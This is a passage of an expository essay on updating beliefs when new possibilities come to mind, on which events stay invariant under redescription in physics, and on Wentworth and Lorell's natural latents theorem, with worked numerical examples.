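Mahtani's explanation is that people can have attitudes to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. Suppose you run the kitchen tap and the shower goes cold. The man singing in the shower shouts to the landlord that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. If this is your first visit to what looks like a shared flat, you will be only mildly surprised. If you are a close friend of Bob and the landlord, have often stayed in their small flat and have never heard of anyone else living there, you will be astonished. The other tenant hadn't occurred to you in either case, so your conscious opinions about the singer could have been the same. Mahtani argues that the difference in surprise must come from an attitude you already had, just as someone can know the answer to a quiz question without being able to recall it.

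On one version of this view, you already had a probability for the other tenant but weren't attending to that possibility, so ordinary conditionalization can explain the change. Something in the voice may bring another tenant to mind and also make one more likely. By contrast, seeing a different coin with Stonehenge on it brings the engraving to mind without making tails more likely.

This account works well when some observation sets off the thought. It is less helpful when a possibility simply occurs to someone, and Mahtani says that she is only gesturing at an answer there. She also sets aside radically new concepts, which matter most when one scientific theory replaces another. For example, it is hard to see what attitude a chemist in 1700 could have had to heavy water. The account is also difficult to apply to a computer program, because the designers would have to decide what counts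 as the program's attitude to a state that its model doesn't contain.

### Settling the link first

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two tasks that the earlier rules combined. The agent first revises its awareness by deciding which propositions in its new state of mind are the same as which old ones. It then extends its beliefs to the new propositions. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of awareness revision, and that a version of reverse Bayesianism that starts from the result of that revision can handle the cases.

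A link between new and old states, like the one used for the jar, could determine which of Bradley's two seemingly conflicting rules applies. If the coin's owner links Stonehenge to the old state in which the coin lands tails, the change is a refinement. Bradley's first rule then keeps heads and tails at 0.5, and some of lion's probability moves to Stonehenge. If the guest in the flat links the other tenant to no old state, the change is an expansion. Bradley's second rule then keeps the landlord and Bob equally probable, and the probability of "a tenant" rises because that event now includes a state from outside the old model.

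It is then difficult to choose the link without looking ahead to the probabilities it will produce. The meanings of the words don't settle the choice, since another tenant counts as a tenant just as Stonehenge counts as a tails side. Roussos leaves the choice to the agent but recommends a conservative one, which keeps any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the discovery hasn't affected. He works this out for a special case and describes the proposal as partial. It also doesn't address the cinema example, where the probability changed even though the link was never in doubt.

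### Keeping a place for "something else"

De Canson's catch-all for whatever the agent hasn't thought of offers another solution, because a new possibility can take its probability from the catch-all. In Schipper's example with coloured balls, someone expects red with probability 1/2, blue with 1/4 and some new colour with 1/4. After a green ball turns up, they can divide the new-colour quarter between green and colours they still haven't seen, so red and blue keep their exact probabilities as well as their ratio.

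Both of Mahtani's cases fit this pattern if the catch-all is in the right place. Suppose the guest had given the landlord 0.45, Bob 0.45 and "someone else" 0.1. The guest can now split "someone else" into another tenant (0.06) and other people (0.04). For the coin, the catch-all belongs inside tails, with heads at 0.5, lion at 0.45 and "some other engraving" at 0.05. In both cases, every event in the old model keeps its probability. The old model doesn't fix the probability of "a tenant", because "someone else" might or might not be a tenant. That probability could have been anything from 0.45 to 0.55, and it is now 0.51.

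De Canson argues that we can know a good deal about something without knowing its content, in reply to the objection that nobody could choose a catch-all's probability in a principled way. If the wrapped book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the easiest of the three probabilities to estimate. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to expect that nobody has written the right one yet. Someone with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory", but nobody says that they can't assign supersymmetry a probability.

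She also argues that the standard view already includes a catch-all, so it isn't an extra device for coping with future discoveries. On that view, anyone who has a probability for an event has one for its negation, and the negation of "a novel or poems" is the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can have opinions about vaguely described possibilities, but they deny that rationality clearly requires a catch-all covering everything else that could be true. An agent would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities to know what the catch-all contained.

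De Canson's replies show that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability. But her paper is about how to describe awareness growth, not how probabilities should change afterwards. If thinking of another tenant convinces the guest that that tenant has a 0.2 chance of being the singer, the catch-all's 0.1 isn't enough to cover this, and the guest needs some other rule for deciding which probabilities to lower.

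### What the arguments for conditioning support

Pettigrew tests whether six formal arguments for conditionalization also support a rule for awareness growth. The arguments form three pairs, each with a practical version about money or other payoffs and a version about accuracy, meaning how close the agent's probabilities are to the truth.

| Basis of the argument | Practical version | Accuracy version | Result for awareness growth |
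| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| choose the updating plan with the best expected result | Brown | Greaves and Wallace | no constraint |
| avoid probabilities and plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative | Lewis | Briggs and Pettigrew | each old probability must be an average of the possible new ones |
| choose the new probabilities that the old ones rate most highly | a variant of Gallow's argument | Gallow | keep the old probabilities in a refinement; no constraint in an expansion |

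The first pair fails because the expected result of a plan depends on what the agent might learn and how likely the agent is to learn it. An agent can list the evidence it might receive tomorrow and give each item a probability, but it can't do this for ideas it hasn't had, because listing an idea means having it.

The second pair gives only a weak rule, because someone can defend any change they make after one discovery by claiming that they would have made the opposite change after another. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to raise the probability of "right" to 7/12 if you learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and to lower it to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. This plan satisfies the rule because the two numbers average 1/2, but nothing justifies either change.

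The third pair supports Bradley's first rule. Under the usual measures of accuracy, any set of probabilities has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated with those same probabilities. So if no evidence has arrived and the agent evaluates the options using the old probabilities, the best option is to keep them. In an expansion, the old probabilities can't be used this way because they don't cover the new possibility. Betting on them can even expose the agent to losses. Someone who gives 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative will pay £1 for a bet on each possibility that returns £3 if it wins. Together, the three bets break even if the list is complete, but lose £3 if Jan is a leftist.

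Pettigrew's main objection is that the old probabilities may no longer be the right standard to judge by. He holds that several sets of probabilities can be reasonable given the same evidence, and that the ones someone starts with carry weight only because that person sees the world through them. A new possibility can lead them to reconsider, usually, he thinks, because they realise they would have ended up with different probabilities had they known of it from the start. Learning that Jan might be a leftist can unsettle someone's opinions about her politics, but it won't affect their opinions about what they had for breakfast or how many white rhinos are left.

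This comparison gives different results in Mahtani's cases. A guest who had known from the start that another tenant was possible, and had no reason to favour anyone, would have given each of the three people 1/3, so the probability of "a tenant" rises to 2/3. Someone who had always known about Stonehenge would still have given heads 0.5. By the same comparison, the agent that raised water from 1/3 to 1/2 when it learned about heavy water was right to do so if its original thirds came only from ignorance. But if the agent had counted jars on a shelf and found that a third held water, it should leave water at 1/3.

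A program could make the comparison explicitly if it kept its evidence and a record of how it set its first probabilities. It would add the new state, set the first probabilities again and go through the evidence from the beginning. The result would still depend on how the program divides up the possibilities. If it starts from ignorance, giving each possibility equal probability, and divides water into ten brands, it gives water 10/12, although the brands are no evidence about what the jar holds. Pettigrew doesn't offer a norm to prevent this. He thinks that no rule of rationality settles when old probabilities lose their authority, and he treats this as a question about how people in fact respond.

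### Doubt about the old model

Schipper's 2025 paper shows that even a small doubt about the old probabilities can make an agent appear to break reverse Bayesianism. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in a model where p has probability 1/2 and 1% confident in a model where p has probability 2/3, and it acts on whichever model it thinks most likely. Then it becomes aware of q. A model can now be refined in many ways, depending on how p and not-p are divided between q and not-q. Suppose the agent spreads its 99% evenly over a hundred refined versions of the first model, giving each 0.99%, but considers only one refined version of the second, which keeps the full 1%. That version is now the most likely model, so the agent adopts it, and the probability it assigns to p rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

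Each refined model gives p the same probability as before, and the agent's confidence in each family of models also stays the same. The probability jumps only because the agent acts on a single best model. An agent that averaged over all its models would give p a probability of about 0.502 both before and after. Schipper suggests the example can be read as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or as a reason to generalise it, so that a sufficiently unsettling idea can make someone switch to a different starting model. For a program that keeps only its top-ranked model, the example is a reason to check whether a change in the probability of an old event came from evidence or from how the program counted the alternatives.

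### How people respond in experiments

Becker and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether people follow reverse Bayesianism. In the first of two experiments in their 2022 draft, participants saw prizes drawn from an urn, estimated how likely each prize was, and said how much they would accept to give up a draw. The experimenters then added the contents of a second urn, which held a new prize, and asked again. They had warned some participants that new prizes were possible. In the second experiment, participants drew marbles one at a time from a digital urn without being told which colours it contained.

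Becker and colleagues found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism in either experiment, although participants in the second made a familiar mistake in ordinary Bayesian updating. Participants in the first experiment gave unseen prizes a probability of 0 on average before the surprise, as if the possibility had not occurred to them. In the second experiment, after the final draw, about a third of participants still expected a new colour.

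These conditions favour the rule, because adding red marbles to an urn doesn't change how many black and white ones it contains, which is an obvious reason to keep their ratio. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), reports that people keep to the rule when the new situation contains parts of the old one. When the whole regime might have changed, they eventually abandon their old model and adopt a completely different view of the probabilities.

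## What do invariance principles in physics say about which events survive?

Physicists often describe the same happenings in more than one way, and they usually know exactly how to convert one description into another. For example, if two surveyors measure from different starting points, or two astronauts pass each other at high speed, a formula converts one person's measurements into the other's. Because we know the conversion in advance, we can work out which events keep their meaning across a whole family of descriptions. Physicists call whatever stays the same an invariant.

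### Groups of transformations

A transformation maps each state to a state, possibly the same one. A set of transformations is a group if it contains the result of doing any two of them in a row and the reverse of each one. For example, the quarter, half, three-quarter and full turns of a square table form a group.

Suppose a token sits on one of the table's four corners, numbered in order, so the model has four states. Repeated quarter turns can take any corner to any other, so the only events they leave unchanged are the one that is always true and the one that is never true. If we allow only half and full turns, a half turn swaps corner 1 with corner 3 and corner 2 with corner 4, so the event "the token is on corner 1 or 3" is also invariant.

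A group always divides the states into classes like these pairs of corners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) explains. If we link each state to every state the group can turn it into, these classes are the connected components from the earlier search, and an event is stable exactly when it is invariant. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* gives almost the same definition for whole histories of a system, calling a property invariant under a transformation if the set of histories that have it equals its own inverse image.

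An invariant event also keeps its probability, provided the transformation moves each state's probability to the state it becomes. If corner 1 has probability 0.7 and corner 3 has 0.1, a half turn swaps the two numbers, but the event "corner 1 or corner 3" still has probability 0.8.

### Events, laws and invariance principles

The title of the physicist Eugene Wigner's Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), names three levels of physical knowledge. Events are particular happenings, such as a stone hitting the ground at noon. Laws connect events, so that a physicist can infer some from others. Invariance principles connect laws in a similar way. Wigner called such a principle a "superprinciple" (quoted in Lange 2007, *Laws and meta-laws of nature*).

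Lange's example is Coulomb's law for the force between two electric charges, F = q₁q₂/|r₁ − r₂|². The force depends on the charges' positions only through the distance between them. In suitable units, charges of 2 and 3 at positions 1 and 3 repel each other with a force of 6/4 = 1.5, and moving both charges ten units in the same direction doesn't change this. The principle that absolute position makes no difference applies to the other laws too, so a physicist can use it to learn something about the form of a law before anyone has found the law.

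Wigner thought that science depends on invariance principles. In the extracts that Brading and Castellani (2003) reprint in *Classic texts*, he says that the world is too complicated to understand as a whole, so people divide it into initial conditions, which they treat as accidental, and regularities, which they call laws. This division would be useless if the same essential conditions gave different results at another time or place.

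A conserved quantity stays the same over time, but it isn't necessarily invariant, because it can differ between observers. In the standard pairs Lange lists, energy conservation goes with laws that don't depend on the date, and momentum conservation with laws that don't depend on the place. But energy isn't invariant when the observer changes. A 1 kg puck sliding at 2 metres per second has 2 joules of kinetic energy for someone standing on the ice and none for a skater moving alongside it.

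### Changing the description or changing the situation

A transformation is a symmetry of a law if applying it before time passes gives the same result as applying it afterwards. *Are All Laws of Nature Created Equal?* writes this general test as U T = T U, where T is the transformation and U moves the system forward in time. Suppose that, every second, each body moves halfway towards a fixed centre at position 0. A body at 8 metres moves to 4. If we first push the body 2 metres to the right, it starts at 10 and moves to 5. If we push it after it moves, it ends at 6. The order matters, so the push is not a symmetry of this law.

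If we instead leave the body where it is and measure positions from a point 2 metres further left, the body is at 10, the centre is at 2, and the point halfway between them is at 6, which is the same place as before. A change of coordinates like this works for any law, whether or not it has the symmetry, as long as the formula includes the centre's new position. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about general relativity: requiring equations to hold in all coordinate systems doesn't by itself restrict the theory's content.

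"The body is at 6" therefore describes different situations in the two coordinate systems. If we add "measured from the centre" or "measured from the left-hand point", the sentence describes a single situation, which we can express in either system.

Gauge transformations are also usually changes of description. If a battery's terminals are at 0 and 9 volts, we can add 100 to every voltage in the circuit and call them 100 and 109. The current depends on the difference between the voltages, so it stays the same. In the full theory of electromagnetism, the added amount can vary with place and time. A matching change in a second quantity, the magnetic potential, then keeps the electric and magnetic fields the same.

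This freedom causes a problem for anyone who takes the potentials to be real. We could start adding the extra amount tomorrow, so today's potentials don't determine tomorrow's. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that counting only gauge-invariant quantities as real restores determinism but has a drawback, which the Aharonov–Bohm effect illustrates. Electrons pass on both sides of a coil without entering the magnetic field inside it, yet the pattern they form on a screen shifts when the field changes. The invariant quantity that accounts for the shift belongs to a whole loop around the coil, not to any point on it. So an event about one place may have no invariant counterpart smaller than an event about a region.

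Invariance can determine what an event means without determining its probability. In quantum physics, for example, exchanging two identical particles doesn't produce a new state. Suppose two particles can each be in slot L or slot R, which have equal energy. With labeled particles, there would be four states, and if each had probability 1/4, the event "one particle in each slot" would have probability 1/2. Two helium-4 atoms in thermal equilibrium have only three states, all equally likely, so the event has probability 1/3. Two electrons with the same spin can't share a slot, so for them the event is certain. The event means the same in all three cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Simon Saunders argues that indistinguishability alone can't explain the different probabilities, because classical particles could be indistinguishable too.

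### Before and after at 0.6 of the speed of light

In special relativity, observers in steady relative motion use the same laws and measure the same speed of light. To convert between their measurements, physicists use the Lorentz transformations. With time in seconds and distance in light-seconds, these are

t′ = γ(t − vx) and x′ = γ(x − vt), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²)

and v is the relative speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

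Suppose lamp A flashes at a space station and, by the station's clocks, lamp B flashes 1 second later at a distance of 3 light-seconds. A ship passes the station heading from A towards B at 0.6 times the speed of light (v = 0.6), so γ = 1.25. On the ship, the time from A to B is 1.25 × (1 − 1.8) = −1 second and the distance is 1.25 × (3 − 0.6) = 3 light-seconds, so B flashed first by the ship's clocks. The table compares this with a second case, in which B is nearer and flashes later.

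| Flash B compared with flash A | Station | Ship | x² − t² for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| far lamp | 3 light-seconds away, 1 second later | 3 light-seconds away, 1 second earlier | 8 |
| near lamp | 1 light-second away, 3 seconds later | 1 light-second away on the other side, 3 seconds later | −8 |

The quantity x² − t², called the interval, is the same for every observer in steady motion. Its sign determines whether the order of the flashes can change. B comes first if vx is greater than t. Since v is always less than 1, this requires x to be greater than t, which means light from A can't reach B's position before B flashes. An observer moving at a third of the speed of light finds the flashes simultaneous for the far lamp, and faster observers find them reversed, but no observer can find them reversed for the near lamp.

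Observers therefore agree on whether A flashed before B only for some pairs of flashes. These include almost all the pairs people care about, because light could cross the Earth's diameter in 0.043 seconds, and any two flashes on Earth that are further apart in time than that have the same order for everyone.

The crews can also seem to disagree about probability. Suppose everyone gives the far and near cases a probability of 1/2 each. "A flashed before B" is then certain on the station but has a probability of 1/2 on the ship, because the two crews are using the same words for different events. Both crews agree that "A flashed first by the station's clocks" is certain and that "light from A could have reached B in time" has a probability of 1/2. The first statement survives because it names a frame of reference, and the second because it is invariant.

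### Particles that only some observers find

Quantum field theory has a harder case, in which observers disagree about whether there is anything there. The theory treats a particle as one unit of excitation in a wave pattern of a field. To count particles, an observer sorts the field's waves by their frequency, measured against the observer's own time. Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas (2007), in *The Unruh effect and its applications*, explain that a steadily accelerating observer sorts them differently from an inertial observer, meaning one who isn't accelerating. A region with no particles for the inertial observer contains a warm bath of them for the accelerating one. William Unruh derived this result in 1976, and the temperature of the bath is

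T = ħa/(2πck),

where a is the acceleration, c the speed of light, and ħ and k are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. A bath of one degree above absolute zero takes an acceleration of about 2.5 × 10²⁰ metres per second squared, or 25 billion billion times that of a falling stone.

A detector on the accelerating ship clicks when it jumps from a lower energy level to a higher one. For the inertial observer, there is nothing to absorb and the detector emits a particle as it jumps, while for the accelerating observer it absorbs a particle from the bath. Crispino and colleagues calculate how often the detector clicks in each description and get the same rate. So "this detector clicked" keeps its meaning and probability, but "there was a particle here for the detector to absorb" is true only for the accelerating observer.

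Physicists can still discuss particles by distinguishing two kinds, Minkowski particles for inertial observers and Rindler particles for accelerating ones. *What happens once an accelerating observer has detected a Rindler particle?* (Garcia-Chung, Juárez-Aubry and Sudarsky, 2021) credits Unruh and Robert Wald with showing in 1984 that this relative notion of a particle is consistent. The translation between the two descriptions isn't always one to one. *Emission of pairs of Minkowski photons through the lens of the Unruh effect* (Pêgas, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) studies a moving charge that emits two photons at once in the inertial description. In the accelerating description, this can correspond to scattering a photon, emitting a pair or absorbing a pair, although scattering alone is enough if the charge accelerates uniformly.

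The agreement about clicks concerns one detector with a definite motion. Crispino and colleagues warn that an inertial detector doesn't register the bath, even if it briefly has the same velocity as the accelerating one. "A detector here would click" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the detector moves. Observers who agree on the click may still not know what follows from it. In the usual account of quantum measurement, the click changes the state of the field at once, even in a region that no signal from the detector can reach. Garcia-Chung and colleagues point out that if gravity responded to this change, people might be able to send messages faster than light. They list ways physics could prevent this, and suspect that the answer depends on solving the quantum measurement problem.

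### Why microscopic detail often stops mattering

Every redescription in a group can be undone, but physicists also use redescriptions that discard detail. The main method is renormalisation, which can be illustrated with a long chain of tiny magnets. Each magnet points up or down, and neighbours point the same way with probability 0.95. If we drop every second magnet from the model, two magnets that become neighbours point the same way when the dropped magnet between them matched both or neither, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The result is another chain of the same kind, with neighbours less likely to match, so we can repeat the step.

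| Spacing of the magnets still in the model | Probability that neighbours agree, first chain | The same for a chain that starts at 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 0.715 | 0.502 |
| 16 | 0.593 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

The detailed chain is an extension of each thinned one in Tao's sense, so events about the remaining magnets keep their meaning and probability. Both chains end up at 0.5, so neither has an overall direction at large scales. This holds for any strength of influence between neighbours short of certainty. The distance over which agreement fades does depend on that strength, and is about 64 magnets for the first chain and 8 for the second.

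In three dimensions the steps are usually approximate, and they can lead to more than one result. The magnets line up only below a critical temperature. Close to that temperature, most differences between materials shrink with each step, and only a few grow. Materials that differ only in the ways that shrink behave the same at large scales near the critical point, which physicists call universality.

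Fluids belong to the same class as magnets that can only point up or down. As a liquid and its vapour approach the critical temperature, T_c, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^0.326. Getting ten times closer to T_c cuts the difference by a little more than half in both water and carbon dioxide. But T_c itself depends on the forces between the molecules, and is 374°C for water and 31°C for carbon dioxide. A chemist who revises a model of those forces may have to change the probability of "the critical temperature is above 30°C", but has no reason to change the probability of "the exponent is between 0.32 and 0.33".

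The exponent would still change if a new theory changed the number of dimensions or the directions in which the magnets can point. It is 0.125 for magnets of this kind in a flat layer, and about 0.37 for magnets in three dimensions that can point in any direction.

Leaving out detail can even create a symmetry. Physicists regard their best-tested quantum field theories as approximations that hold at low energies and leave out the heaviest particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such an approximation may have "accidental" symmetries that the deeper theory lacks. The usual example is the rule that prevents protons from decaying. The rule does not hold in many proposed deeper theories, although no one has yet observed a proton decay.

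### When the group itself changes

Whether something is invariant depends on which group of transformations is chosen beforehand. Before Einstein, physicists converted between moving observers with the Galilean transformations, t′ = t and x′ = x − vt. For the far lamp, with the ship again moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, these give different results from the Lorentz transformations.

| From flash A to flash B | Station | Ship, Galilean | Ship, Lorentz |
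| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| time in seconds | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| distance in light-seconds | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| x² − t² | 8 | 4.76 | 8 |

The distance of 3 in the last column is a coincidence, and other speeds would change it. A physicist in 1890 who looked for invariants correctly would have concluded that the time between the flashes was invariant and that "A flashed before B" was safe for every pair, and would have had no reason to consider the interval. Experience would have supported this, because for a train at 30 metres per second, the Lorentz transformations change the time between the two flashes by less than a millionth of a second.

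Wigner (1964), in *Symmetry and conservation laws*, notes that bodies in Aristotle's physics come to absolute rest when nothing keeps them moving. "The ship is at rest" was therefore true or false for everyone, until Galileo's principle of relativity made it depend on the observer. Einstein's special relativity later removed absolute simultaneity and left two quantities that the word "mass" could refer to.

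When a group gets larger, more states fall into the same class and fewer events are invariant, so making it smaller keeps all the old invariant events and may add new ones. Until the 1950s, physicists assumed that the laws were the same for a process and its mirror image. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out in 1956 that nobody had tested this for the weak nuclear force, and Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues soon showed that the assumption was false. Every event kept its meaning, but some changed probability. Mirror symmetry implies that electrons from decaying nuclei are equally likely to leave along the nuclear spin or against it, but Wu found that more left against it.

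Physics thus offers a reliable method for finding what survives known redescriptions, but weaker grounds for predicting what will survive the next theory. Wigner was more hopeful. In a 1965 paper that Lange quotes, he and two co-authors expected invariances to hold for laws that nobody yet understood. Lange explains that we can expect this of a symmetry only if it is a requirement that any law must meet, because a new law could lack a symmetry that is just a by-product of the laws we have. He leaves it to science to find out which symmetries, if any, are requirements.

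The record so far is mixed. The weak and strong nuclear forces, which physicists understood only decades after 1905, obey the Lorentz transformations. But the weak force violates mirror symmetry, and in general relativity the Lorentz transformations hold exactly only in the limit of very small regions. Some doubt also remains about what the successes prove. *Should physical symmetries guide metaphysics?* interprets Wigner's principles as norms for what physicists will accept as a law, and asks why a norm should tell us anything about how the world is.

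An observer can also have the wrong group without any means of noticing. The physicist Sidney Coleman imagined a little man living inside a huge magnet. The laws there have no preferred direction, but the man would have trouble discovering this because the magnetic field affects all his experiments. He might count "the needle points north" as an event that any observer would recognise. Strong evidence for a group doesn't remove this risk. In a 1918 lecture on the theory that had replaced the old view of space and time, the mathematician David Hilbert told his students that everyday life and the most demanding sciences had agreed completely with the old view, and that even the boldest speculations of astronomers had confirmed it in detail (quoted in *Invariance Principles as Regulative Ideals*, 2008).

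## Can a concept be guaranteed a place in models not yet built?

A physicist must choose a group of transformations before listing invariants, and the next theory may use a different group. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell avoid this choice by asking which concepts must appear in every model that makes the same predictions about some shared data, including models nobody has built yet. The concepts they study are latent variables, such as the contents of a jar or the temperature of a gas.

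### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of a sealed jar that holds either water or oil. A machine samples the top and bottom of the jar and prints a report on each sample, giving the name of the liquid and whether the sample was clear or cloudy. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every pair of reports, as the table shows.

| Top report | Bottom: water, clear | Bottom: water, cloudy | Bottom: oil, clear | Bottom: oil, cloudy |
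| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water, clear | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| water, cloudy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| oil, clear | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| oil, cloudy | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

X₁ is the top report and X₂ is the bottom report. Alice explains them with a latent variable L, the kind of liquid. Bob uses his own latent variable M, perhaps a detailed chemical analysis with no mention of water or oil.

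A latent variable mediates between two parts of the data if the parts are independent once we know its value. L mediates between the top and bottom samples in this way. Water samples are cloudy with probability 0.2 and oil samples with probability 0.4, so a cloudy top sample raises the probability that the bottom one is cloudy from 0.3 to 0.33. But if we know that the jar holds water, that probability is 0.2 whatever the top sample looked like.

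A latent variable is redundant if each part of the data is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which someone can tell from any small patch of a photograph of it. L is redundant too, because each report names the liquid.

A natural latent is a latent variable that both mediates and is redundant. The theorem assumes that L and M both mediate and that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the data. Under those assumptions, L is a function of every such M if and only if L is natural.

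### Proving both directions

Suppose L is redundant. Then there are functions f₁ and f₂ with L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The equality f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) also holds in Bob's model, because it involves only the reports, and he gives them the same probabilities as Alice.

Let m be a value of Bob's latent M, and let p be the probability, given m, that the top report names water. The reports always name the same liquid, so the bottom report also names water with probability p, and so do both together. Since M mediates, the reports are independent given m, so the probability that both name water is also p². Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1. Each value of M thus determines whether the jar holds water, and the same argument works for any other value of L.

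For the other direction, suppose Alice knows that L is a function of Bob's latent for every model Bob might have. Bob might use the top report, X₁, as his latent. This is allowed because once we know X₁, learning X₂ tells us nothing more about X₁. So X₁ must determine L. Bob might instead use the bottom report, X₂, so X₂ must determine L too. L is therefore redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

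The first half of the proof doesn't require L to mediate, but the last step of the second half does. Without mediation, Alice's latent could be a constant, which every model determines but which carries no information, as a reader noted in the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper. If L does mediate, applying the first half of the proof with L in Bob's place shows that every other redundant variable is a function of L. A natural latent is therefore the largest concept with the guarantee. An agent whose goal concerns one event, such as "the jar holds water", needs only redundancy.

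### What happens to the probability

The theorem concerns meaning. In Bob's model, the event "the jar holds water" corresponds to the values of M that determine L to be water. It also keeps its probability, because L is a function of the reports:

P(L = water) = P(f₁(X₁) = water) = 0.5 in both models.

If Alice and Bob learn part of a report, they also update this probability in the same way. Other evidence could still lead them to different probabilities, because the theorem allows their models to disagree about anything outside the two reports. For example, a label on the jar might persuade Alice but not Bob.

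The theorem considers a single set of probabilities, but the agreement also has to hold for each action the agent might take. If someone pours oil on top of the water, the top report is "oil" and the bottom report is "water", a combination to which both models gave probability 0. f₁ and f₂ then give different answers, so "the kind of liquid" no longer has a single value.

Redundancy resolves the ties that de Blanc's method couldn't break when two kinds of water behaved alike. Bob can read L from a report and note which values of M go with it, so he can't swap the labels. Wentworth and Lorell leave this matching to the agents, because their theorem proves only that a translation exists.

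### When the records only nearly agree

Few real records agree perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, an event with probability 0.99 has 0.08 bits, and a certain event has none. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about L that remains, on average, after seeing one part of the data. The mediation error, ε_med, is the mutual information that remains between the parts once we know M. The result is

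H(L given M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see why, suppose we know M and then learn X₁. At most ε_red of uncertainty about L is left, so we only need to limit how much learning X₁ reduced that uncertainty. Learning X₁ can reduce it by giving us information about X₂, which contributes at most ε_med, or by removing uncertainty about L that would remain even if we knew X₂, which contributes at most another ε_red.

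In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually match. After seeing the second batch, her uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits on average. Most of this uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, which have a prior probability of about 0.06. The median becomes harder to predict as the bias approaches one half.

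The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0 and the bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.041 bits. Someone who knows the bias and guesses the median will be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

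This also limits how much the probability can change. When the remaining uncertainty is ε bits, the best guess is wrong with probability at most ε/2. So in any model whose latent makes the batches independent, "the first batch has more heads than tails" has a counterpart whose probability is within 0.029 of the original. The median is not a natural latent, because knowing it doesn't make the batches independent. If Carol knows only that both batches had more heads than tails, seeing 900 heads in the first still makes about 900 in the second more likely.

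### Temperature and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas. The motion of the atoms is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

De Blanc's agent had to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it lost the inputs to its goal when it adopted quantum physics. The theorem doesn't help if the observables are the positions and speeds of classical atoms, because the quantum model may not contain them. Thermometer readings are a better choice. If a quantum model predicts the same readings, and its latents explain why the readings agree, it must determine whatever each reading records about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use such checks to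 see whether their concepts are likely to outlast the current theory. The two theories need to agree only about the chosen data, so the theorem can still apply when the new theory predicts other things differently, as new theories usually do.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how close noisy measurements can come to having a natural latent. It measures redundancy error by what the second reading would add to the first, ignoring anything that neither reveals. For any latent and any data, the two redundancy errors then satisfy

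R₁ + R₂ = I(L; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + E,

where I is mutual information and E is the mediation error. Suppose the temperature and the thermometers' errors follow bell curves, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.9. The readings share 1.198 bits. The true temperature explains all of their agreement, so E is 0, but it carries 2.124 bits about them. The difference is 0.926 bits, or 0.463 for each reading, and no other complete explanation does better.

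More accurate thermometers don't reduce the error for each reading, which rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1 and is 0 only if the readings are identical. A second reading of equal quality halves the variance of the estimate, however small it already is, and this adds half a bit of information. The same applies to estimating the bias of a die from two long runs of rolls. Leaving 0.1 bits of the agreement unexplained works better, reducing the error for each reading from 0.46 to 0.24 bits. But at this correlation, at least one of the errors must be 0.18 bits or more.

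These limits are a problem for exact quantities, but much less so for events. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats a die's bias as determined by the rolls only to reasonable precision. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 15°C to 25°C, and two thermometers are each typically off by 0.1°C. Their readings fall on opposite sides of 20°C about 1.1% of the time, or 0.11% if the thermometers are ten times as accurate. So a goal of keeping the room above 20°C can have a strong guarantee even though neither reading reveals the exact temperature.

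### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the data are independent given the value of something that each part determines on its own. The jar reports meet this condition. If we draw a line between each pair of reports that can occur together, the resulting graph has two connected components, water and oil, and the reports are independent within each component.

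Even a little noise breaks the condition. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) relates natural latents to two measures from information theory. One is the Gács–Körner common information, which is the entropy of the component label. The other, introduced by Aaron Wyner in 1975, is the least information a latent can carry about the data while still explaining all of the agreement. An exact natural latent exists only when both measures equal the mutual information. The table applies this to two reports that each name one of two equally likely liquids and sometimes disagree.

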